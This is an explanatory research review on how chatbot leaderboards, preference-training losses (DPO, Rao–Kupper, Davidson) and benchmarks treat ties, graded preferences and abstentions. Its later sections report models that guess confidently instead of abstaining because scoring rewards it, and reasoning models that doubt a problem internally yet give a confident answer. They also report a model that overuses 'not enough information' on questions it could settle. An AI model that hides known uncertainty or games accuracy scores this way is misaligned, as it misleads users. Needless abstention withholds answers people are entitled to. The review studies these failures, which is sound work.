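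Preferences between the models were much more stable than "both are bad" votes. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points on unchanged pairs, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This supports the argument for forced choice that comparing two replies requires no standard for what counts as good.

### What merging the two kinds of draw hides

Many ranking methods count a tie and a vote for "both are bad" in the same way, as half a win for each model. Suppose 100 people vote on each of these pairs:

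| Pair | A is better | B is better | Tie | Both are bad | A's score with draws as half-wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two good models | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 55% |
| Two poor models | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 55% |

A company choosing a model for its customers could reasonably use either model from the first pair and neither from the second, but both pairs get the same merged score.

Merging "both are bad" votes with ties can also make models look closer than they are. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner, and model A wins two thirds of those. If the other 36% count as half a win for each model, A leads by about 75 rating points. If voters become stricter and 14% of all votes switch from picking a winner to "both are bad", the lead falls to about 58 points, even though A still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

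Even a separate count of "both are bad" votes can mislead if voters' standards change. Across the whole site, the share of these votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved enough that an average one from the end would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the start. Voters also became stricter, which roughly cancelled out the effect of better models on the raw share.

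### How Arena counts them now

Arena's own descriptions leave unclear how it treats ties. The *FAQ* does not mention them. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the open-source code behind its leaderboards, describes an extension of Bradley–Terry that adjusts for style, but it does not describe a separate model for ties.

Arena's leaderboard probably treats a tie and "both are bad" as the same result, though the best recent evidence is indirect. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes its ratings as fitted in the same way as Arena's leaderboard, counts both as half a win for each model. Bakshi and colleagues also describe half-wins as Arena's rule.

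Researchers who reuse Arena's votes differ in how they score ties and "both are bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties as half-wins but excludes "both are bad". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a coded version of a public set of Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 and "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. This keeps some information about quality, but a model gets the same score for losing to an excellent reply as for matching a terrible one. Newer ranking methods don't always separate ties from "both are bad". *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable each voter is but has only one code for a draw, 0.5.

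### Giving "both are bad" its own place in the model

At least one recent method does separate them. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, extend Rao–Kupper by adding an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed strength of 1. If the real models have strengths a and b, and λ controls how common ties are, the probabilities are:

- A is better: a / (a + λb + 1)
- B is better: b / (b + λa + 1)
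- both are bad: 1 / (a + b + 1)
- tie: whatever remains

With λ = 2, two pairs with the same ratio of strengths get quite different predictions:

| Strengths of A and B | A is better | B is better | Tie | Both are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 4 | 47% | 19% | 26% | 8% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 12% | 40% |

Bradley–Terry would treat the pairs alike, because it uses only the ratio. Here the strengths also say something about absolute quality.

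The method also accounts for the prompt. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and estimate every model's strength on it, along with λ, so an easy question can have a higher tie rate than a hard one. They used the estimates to send each prompt to the model most likely to do well. In January 2025 this system came first on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the best single model it could choose from. This is good evidence for choosing a model by prompt, but it doesn't show how much the separate treatment of "both are bad" contributed, because they didn't test a version without it on the site.

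Rising standards are a problem for this method too, because the imaginary model's strength is fixed at 1. If voters became twice as demanding, the method would put the first pair's strengths at 4 and 2 instead of 8 and 4, as if both models had got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest correcting for this with unchanged models as a reference. For each of 18 such models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs without that model and subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

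They also suggest asking voters two questions about every comparison: which reply is better, as a forced choice, and whether the replies are acceptable. The ranking would then keep comparisons where a voter finds both replies poor, and changes in what voters find acceptable would show up in the second answer. But a strict forced choice would also remove the plain tie, so the first question should probably keep "about the same" as an answer.

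## Training models on ties and graded preferences

A draw on Chatbot Arena changes only the ratings of the two models compared. Developers also train models on human comparisons, and when a rater has to record a tie as a win, that label can change how the trained model writes.

### Forced labels on equal replies

Preference labels reach a model by one of two routes. The first goes through a reward model. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, the reward model learns by reducing a loss of

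−log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

The loss for each label is −log σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry win probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. It never reaches zero, so each label pushes the winner's score further above the loser's.

The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same loss without a separate reward model. A reply's score is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to write it than when training began. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a score gap of 2 means that the winner has become e^20, or about 485 million, times likelier relative to the loser. Spread over a 200-word reply, this is a change of only about 10% per word.

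The right gap between the two responses' likelihoods depends on what share of people prefer the winner. Chen and colleagues cite a result that if a share γ of people do, ideal DPO training multiplies the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's by (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is 58 when γ is 60% and 1, meaning no change, when γ is 50%. In the loss, a single forced label is equivalent to γ = 100%, for which no finite factor is large enough. Training on an equally preferred pair therefore widens a gap that should stay at zero.

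Two opposite labels on the same pair would cancel, because their average loss is lowest when the model scores both responses equally. But most training sets compare each pair only once, so labels can cancel only across different pairs. If the responses that annotators pick when forced to choose tend to be longer, the model learns to prefer longer responses. If those responses have nothing in common, the model can memorise them but learns no general rule.

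### A loss for ties

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with the two standard tie models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. Each then gives one loss for pairs with a winner and another for ties. With η = ln ν, the Rao–Kupper losses are

- win: −log σ(d − η)
- tie: −log σ(d − η) − log σ(−d − η) − log(ν² − 1)

and the Davidson losses are

- win: log(1 + e^−d + νe^(−d/2))
- tie: log((e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν) / ν).

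Both tie losses are smallest when the two replies score equally (d = 0). In the Davidson version, e^(d/2) and e^(−d/2) are reciprocals, and the sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is lowest when both are 1. In the Rao–Kupper version, the first term falls as d grows and the second rises. The two terms are mirror images around d = 0, so their slopes cancel there.

Chen and colleagues set ν so that equally good replies tie half the time (3 for Rao–Kupper and, in the notation used here, 2 for Davidson). The losses are then:

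| Gap d | DPO, forced winner | Rao–Kupper win | Rao–Kupper tie | Davidson win | Davidson tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 1.40 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.08 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

When a pair is labeled with a forced winner, the training loss falls as the model scores the winner further above the other item, whereas a tie label makes the loss rise as the gap between the two scores widens. A wide gap on a tied pair adds more to the loss under the Rao–Kupper model than under the Davidson model.

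### Adding ties to DPO and to its variants

To test these losses, Chen and colleagues needed both clearly different and nearly equal pairs. For translation into English, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and used an automatic measure to score the results against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as a tie. Ties made up half of the translation pairs and about 15% of the summary pairs.

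Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, counting the slightly higher-scoring reply as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the starting model. With ties included, the two variants did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they changed the starting model less. The smaller change is useful when the starting model has other abilities worth keeping, but the ties did not raise the best quality that training could reach.

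The effect on the scores was larger. Chen and colleagues tested Chinese-to-English models on new pairs, using the Rao–Kupper formula to sort each pair into "winner" or "tie". These are the results with β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | Spread of score gaps on ties (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
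| Rao–Kupper variant, clear and tied pairs | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

A gap of 13 corresponds to a win probability above 99.999%. When developers discard ties, as Llama 3's did with pairs of similar quality, the model therefore still strongly favours one reply in close calls, and which reply it favours is close to arbitrary.

These ties were based on automatic scores rather than human labels. Two translations with the same score can differ in ways a reader would notice, so the experiment shows how the losses handle near-equal scores, but not how they would handle ties reported by human raters.

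### Do forced labels on ties average out?

Defenders of binary labels can reply that guesses on equal pairs are only noise, which more data will remove. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what remains if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie. Even with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model then estimates a gap of

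d + log((2ν + (1 + ν²)e^−d) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^−d))

when the true gap is d. The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so every preference looks weaker than it is.

This bias grows as ties become more common. For small gaps, the formula implies that the estimated gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate between equally good replies. The shrinkage is only 4% if such replies tie 20% of the time, 25% if they tie 50% of the time, and 44% if they tie 67% of the time. The ranking of the replies never changes. Coin flips at realistic tie rates are therefore a weak argument against forced labels.

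Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested a correction that subtracts the bias during DPO. On a very small model, the best setting, ν = 5, raised accuracy on held-out human preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. On a larger model, the corrected version won 54–56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, with two LLMs as judges. But ν = 5 implies that equally good replies tie two thirds of the time, and the same two LLMs found ties in only about 0.5% and 2% of the pairs in this dataset. The correction may instead have helped because, as Liu, Ge and Zhu note, it resembles a margin, which requires the winner to lead by a set amount.

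Their final experiment is more informative about forced labels. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and one with the Rao–Kupper losses on sets with different shares of LLM-labelled ties. The tie-aware model's advantage grew with the share of ties and was clearest when every pair was a tie. In that case, the tie-aware model should have learned nothing, because DPO starts with every gap at zero, where the tie loss is already at its minimum. Its advantage suggests that the forced labels on these pairs made the ordinary DPO model worse than no training would have. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which gives each pair a probability of being a tie, reports a similar pattern. Its lead over ordinary DPO was 8.3 points with no added ties and 18.5 points at the highest rate of added ties.

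Breaking ties by habit does more damage than breaking them at random, because habitual choices don't average out. If raters settle 70% of ties in favour of the longer reply, the loss on those pairs is lowest when the longer reply scores 0.85 higher. For DPO with β = 0.1, this multiplies the longer reply's probability relative to the shorter one's by almost 5,000. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the general point that more comparisons from the same source do not remove a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature.

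The remedy it describes adds pairs with forced labels to the training data. The two replies in each pair differ only in irrelevant features, and a random draw picks the winner. Because the draw is fair, these features cannot predict which reply wins. Moya and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that adding such pairs to DPO training reduced reliance on the irrelevant features. A forced label on a tie is therefore harmless, or even useful, if it is random, but a rater who has to pick a winner cannot guarantee that the choice is random.

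### Recording how much better one reply is

Developers have tried to capture more of what raters know by asking how strong each preference is. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), raters had to pick one of two replies and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The grade set a margin m in the reward model's loss, −log σ(d − m), where d is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Stronger preferences had larger margins. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a "significantly better" reply had to score 3 points above the rejected one to reach the loss that equal scores would give without a margin.

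The finished reward model agreed with the raters more often when they had graded their preference as stronger. On helpfulness, it picked the response they preferred 80.7% of the time when they had rated that response significantly better, 67.5% for better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% for negligibly better or unsure. The last figure is not far above chance. Raters who were unsure may have been guessing, or they may have seen small differences that the reward model missed.

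Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset also could not rate two replies as equal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. Their data offer some support for this. Annotators had also scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and for 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the combined preference labels still favoured one reply.

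As with HelpSteer3, averaging the labels produced ties. The researchers excluded the tied pairs (22% of the total) from training, along with another 10% on which annotators differed widely. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but much of that rise follows directly from removing the pairs they disagreed about.

With 6,766 training pairs left, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three ways to train a reward model. The first ignored the grades, and the second used them to add a margin to the loss. The third multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, which is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two replies, models trained the first two ways scored 91.5% and the third 92.7%. When training started from a model already trained on the separate helpfulness scores, the results were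 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, in the same order. The grades therefore helped a little, and they helped most when used to multiply the loss.

### What "slightly better" means as a number

Margins and multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose giving each label a meaning that raters can learn. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer the reply, and "same" that 50% do. A label with value z then gives the loss

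−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d),

which is lowest when the predicted win probability equals z. For "slightly better" that is a gap of 1.10, and for "same" it is zero. A tie can therefore enter ordinary training as half a win for each side, without a separate tie model.

The method's one assumption is that the labels' values average out to the true share of people who prefer the reply. If 80% of people prefer reply A, binary labels have the right average when 80% of them are "A". With a "same" option, 60% could be "A" and 40% "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The second set has a lower variance (0.06 instead of 0.16), so 100 of its labels estimate the true share as precisely as about 270 binary labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage, and in their account binary labels also average out to the true share, but slowly.

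The assumption is doubtful when everyone agrees that one reply is better but the difference is small, such as a single typo. The value should then be close to 100%, but most raters would call the corrected reply "slightly better", which the method would convert to 75%. To address this, the suggested guideline has raters estimate what other people would choose, which is a different task from reporting their own preference.

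Their experiments test the theory under ideal conditions, because they simulated the raters. A large reward model supplied the "true" share for each pair, and the labels were random draws that satisfied the assumption exactly. The simulated "slightly better" had a value of 0.8 instead of 0.75. Two small models trained on these labels got the following accuracies on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
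| --- | --- | --- |
| Two answers | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three answers, including "same" | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five answers | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding "same", and finer grades added less than a point. On new pairs from the training source, the differences were at most about half a point.

In a second experiment, the total stayed at 32,768 pairs while the share of ties rose from none to all. With only ties, the reward models failed, because giving every reply the same score satisfies every label. With up to 75% ties, accuracy on the training source was slightly higher than with none, while RewardBench accuracy varied without a pattern. Replacing three quarters of the winners with ties therefore did almost no harm to accuracy. The ties may have been about as informative as the winners they replaced, or the remaining 8,192 pairs with a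 winner may have been enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would show which explanation is right.

### Learning the thresholds between grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the Rao–Kupper model from one threshold on each side to several. The grade depends on how many thresholds the perceived gap between the two responses passes. Training estimates the thresholds along with the scores, so the meaning of each grade is learned from the data.

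For example, if the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for reply B, and A's true lead is 1, raters call A much better 12% of the time, better 26%, slightly better 24% and equal to B 20%. They prefer B the remaining 18%. Liu, Pan and colleagues had objected that developers would have to tune several settings by hand if Rao–Kupper were extended to more grades. Learning the thresholds largely avoids this problem.

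Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and compared their method with three older losses. The soft-label loss, like that of Liu, Pan and colleagues, treats each grade as a fixed probability. These are the average RewardBench scores for the best version of the new method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions:

| Training data and model | Margin | Multiplier | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
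| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Average | 75.4% | 76.8% | 73.8% | 78.5% |

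Learned thresholds came first in three of the six settings and had the best average. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they beat all three older losses in four of six settings. The ranking changes so much between models that a lead of a point or two in one row means little.

The comparison with a plain binary loss is clearer. Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench with the binary loss and 282 with learned thresholds. The average score gap on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of that drop in the gap may come from a change of scale, since the method penalises large thresholds and so probably keeps all the scores closer together. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on errors by its typical score gap.

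Learned thresholds also partly address the objection that raters use scales differently. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one grade, the thresholds moved to compensate, and the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when every label was shifted. But the method learns one set of thresholds for all raters. If half of the raters are cautious and half are not, as with the two vendors behind HelpSteer3, no single set fits both groups. Separate thresholds for each vendor or rater would be a natural extension, if each had labelled enough pairs.

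### When raters disagree

Averaging three raters into one label treats their disagreement as error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. For MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies and at least one preference was stronger than slight. By this definition, 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs diverged.

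They then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was a factor in about 40% of the sampled pairs. In one, raters disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. An unclear request was a factor in about a fifth. Mistakes in the replies, which a more careful rater might have caught, were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

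Reward models trained in the usual way barely distinguish such splits from agreement. One trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores rated the better reply 1.57 points higher when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 points higher when they disagreed, and 0.86 points higher when most called a tie. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favor replies that only one side prefers almost as strongly as replies that everyone prefers.

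A tie label would not fully solve this, because it would cover both pairs in which raters find both replies fine and pairs in which half the raters hate each reply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each reply's score, so the difference between two scores also has a mean and a variance. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts ties from 90% of raters. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts ties from only 20% and significant preferences, split between the two replies, from 45%.

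This model chose the preferred reply on MultiPref about as often as a standard one (66.4% and 66.3%). It was better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.615 compared with the standard model's 0.458, where 0.5 is chance. That is still weak, and probably not good enough to decide which pairs to remove from training. But it shows that a reward model can learn something about disagreement without getting worse at choosing the preferred reply. An earlier version of the approach, which ignored ties and grades, chose the preferred reply only 53.3% of the time.

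### Are graded labels worth the extra time?

Grades take longer to give than binary labels, and the same money could buy more binary labels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) has the only figure for the extra time. Five labellers were shown more than 25,000 pairs of replies and asked how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. They reported informally that this took about 6–10% longer than picking a winner. At 8%, 100 binary labels take as long as about 93 priced ones.

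Whitfill and Slocum wanted prices rather than binary labels because a model cannot improve on every prompt at once. In one DPO run, 27% of the prompts they tracked ended with a higher loss. Binary labels don't show which prompts to sacrifice. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another fixes the style of two harmless replies, the second wins two comparisons to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the preferred model from binary labels alone, even with unlimited labels to average out the noise from guessing.

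They tested the idea on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. After full training on the priced pairs, it favoured the better reply in 51.6% of pairs, about as often as ordinary DPO (51.1%). When each pair was weighted by its price, it did better, with 56.7% compared with 52.8% for ordinary DPO. In exchange, it did worse than ordinary DPO on style.

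A simulation in the same paper comes closest to a comparison at equal cost. Training on exact score differences for 2,000 steps produced a better model than training on binary labels for more than 14,000 steps. Graded labels could therefore be worth buying even if they cost several times as much. But the simulated labels were error-free and came from the same kind of reward model that scored the results, while the prices people assign are much noisier.

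No published experiment appears to compare models trained on binary labels from one group of raters with models trained on grades or ties from another group paid for the same number of hours. Such a test would also need to consider other uses of the money. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that when the budget is small, choosing informative pairs yields better data than picking pairs at random. Binary labels are enough for this gain, so a developer who can afford only one improvement would have to weigh it against adding grades or ties.

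## Scoring abstentions and inconclusive results in benchmarks

A model taking a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) needs an "I don't know" option, just as a rater who cannot pick a winner needs a tie option. Most benchmarks accept "I don't know" as an answer but score it as a failure.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with probability p of being right expects p points from answering and zero from abstaining, so it should answer however small p is. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 such questions, and only one of them guesses on the rest, the one that guesses will average 70% and the other will score 60%.

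Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but the rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains an invented fact.

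*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the instructions told both models how the test would score errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

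Developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release, so the scoring rule can favour models that guess. Some also train models on benchmark questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a new scoring rule would change the choice between finished models, but would change training only where developers train on the benchmark.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

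Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model that is 50% sure expects 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and should abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out.)

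| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 50% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

The practice of penalizing wrong answers is older than language models. Several national exams deduct points for errors. On a five-option question worth one point, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives blind guesses an average score of zero.

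An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving points for abstentions instead of deducting them for errors. With t = 0.75, "I don't know" would get 0.75 points and a wrong answer zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer gets 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention gets zero. All three versions make answering worthwhile at the same level of confidence, but their scores are not interchangeable, since a model that always abstains gets 0.75 under the second version and zero under the other two. Some schemes do both. *I-CALM* (2026) gives 0.4 points for "I don't know" and deducts 1 for an error, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence.

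The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, and a benchmark's designers rarely know who will use the model. Kalai and colleagues accept that any single value is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest stating the threshold in the question and testing at several values, so that a good model has to adjust.

### What happens when models know the rule

To test this approach, Kalai and colleagues gave four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The scores they report for the version without a stated rule imply these results, to within about a percentage point:

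| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with method | Wrong, with method | Abstained, with method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The method removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would reject it. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, the method raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

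The method also raised scores slightly when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but this result is less telling because the method then picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining. The instruction alone had a more interesting effect. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it never to abstain, so some of the abstentions that had lowered its ordinary accuracy reflected caution rather than ignorance.

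With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for an error, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which varied the penalty and asked models for their confidence, also found that models kept answering even when the penalty far outweighed the reward.

A model that answers when it should abstain may be ignoring the scoring rule or overestimating its accuracy. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, so it loses 0.6 points per answer on average. If it reports 60% confidence and still answers, it is ignoring the rule. If it reports 90% confidence, it is following the rule but overestimating its accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a penalty gives the model a reason to abstain but doesn't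 show which of its answers are wrong. To separate the two failures, an evaluator can collect an answer under a "never abstain" rule, ask the model how likely that answer is to be correct, and compare the stated probability with what the model does under a penalty.

Tests that hide the scoring rule are still useful, because people who use chatbots seldom state how sure they want an answer to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a company's documents. It deducts 4 points per error, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%, but does not give the products this rule. It therefore measures how cautious they are by default, but a product built for users who welcome guesses would look worse than it is.

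### Which benchmarks count errors separately

Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined still grade each answer only as right or wrong. Developers often report accuracy as SimpleQA's main score, although its designers did not intend this. Kalai and colleagues also mention a recent "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

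Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the benchmark's highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but that it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on nearly nine tenths of the questions it did not get right. On those figures, it answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones would give a net score of about 19, well below what the record accuracy suggests.

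### Questions that have no answer

A model may abstain because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has none. If the question is about a stranger's birthday, the answer exists and a better-informed model could give it. But suppose an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. More medical knowledge wouldn't help the model work out the dose, so it should ask for the weight.

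The penalty rule gives zero points both when a model abstains and when it says that a question has no answer. Zero is reasonable when the model lacks knowledge, but recognising that a question has no answer is correct and should earn the full point. A grader therefore has to distinguish the two replies. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable".

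The dog question comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have unknown answers, false premises or answers that may have changed since training. Others are subjective, leave out necessary context or don't make clear what the user wants. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems.

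The study tested 20 models and mainly reported recall, the share of questions that called for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. A language model decided which replies counted as abstentions and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

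The most surprising result was that two models trained to reason at length had, on average, 24% lower recall than the models they were built from. Recall fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its recall stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers.

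Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct, definite answers is responsible. One piece of evidence is Tülu, a model whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Its recall dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised recall without many false alarms, so in some of the failures the model seems able to spot the problem but answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying reasoning.

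The reasoning models in that comparison were open models from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The subjective questions need separate treatment, because a neutral answer about values can be a way to avoid the question.

### "None of the above"

Newer models still have trouble with questions that have no answer. Hosseini and colleagues used problems in which a program can check whether a solution exists. One task is to match two groups, such as students and supervisors, so that no student and supervisor would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. When people rank some options equally, stricter versions of this requirement can be impossible to meet. Models had to pick a solution that met the strict requirement from four or five ready-made ones, or answer "none of the above".

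| Model | Chose "none of the above" when a listed solution was valid | Chose it when none was valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 3% |

No model wrongly used the option to abstain on this task, but the models often picked an invalid solution instead of a valid one. Nearly all of these invalid solutions met a weaker version of the requirement.

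Claude Sonnet 4.5, which neglected another abstention option, overused "not enough information to decide" when given incomplete lists of comparisons. With 150 comparisons among 100 items and no such option, it correctly answered every question that the list could settle and got all the others wrong. With the option, it got all the unsettled questions right but only 33% of the settled ones. On an equal mix, its accuracy would have risen from 50% to about 67%, even though it had become much worse at questions it could answer.

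A model can also have high recall without distinguishing impossible problems from possible ones. When GPT-OSS-120B had to construct a matching for 30 people on each side under one of the strict requirements, it correctly returned an empty answer for 97% of the impossible problems, but it also returned one for 97% of the possible problems. It would have received nearly full marks on a benchmark that contained only impossible problems.

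### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

LLM judges can abstain too. In selective judging, a judge gives a verdict when it is confident and passes other cases to a stronger judge or a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple version in which a cheap judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and the highest probability is its confidence. The verdict stands if this confidence exceeds a threshold; otherwise, a stronger LLM decides.

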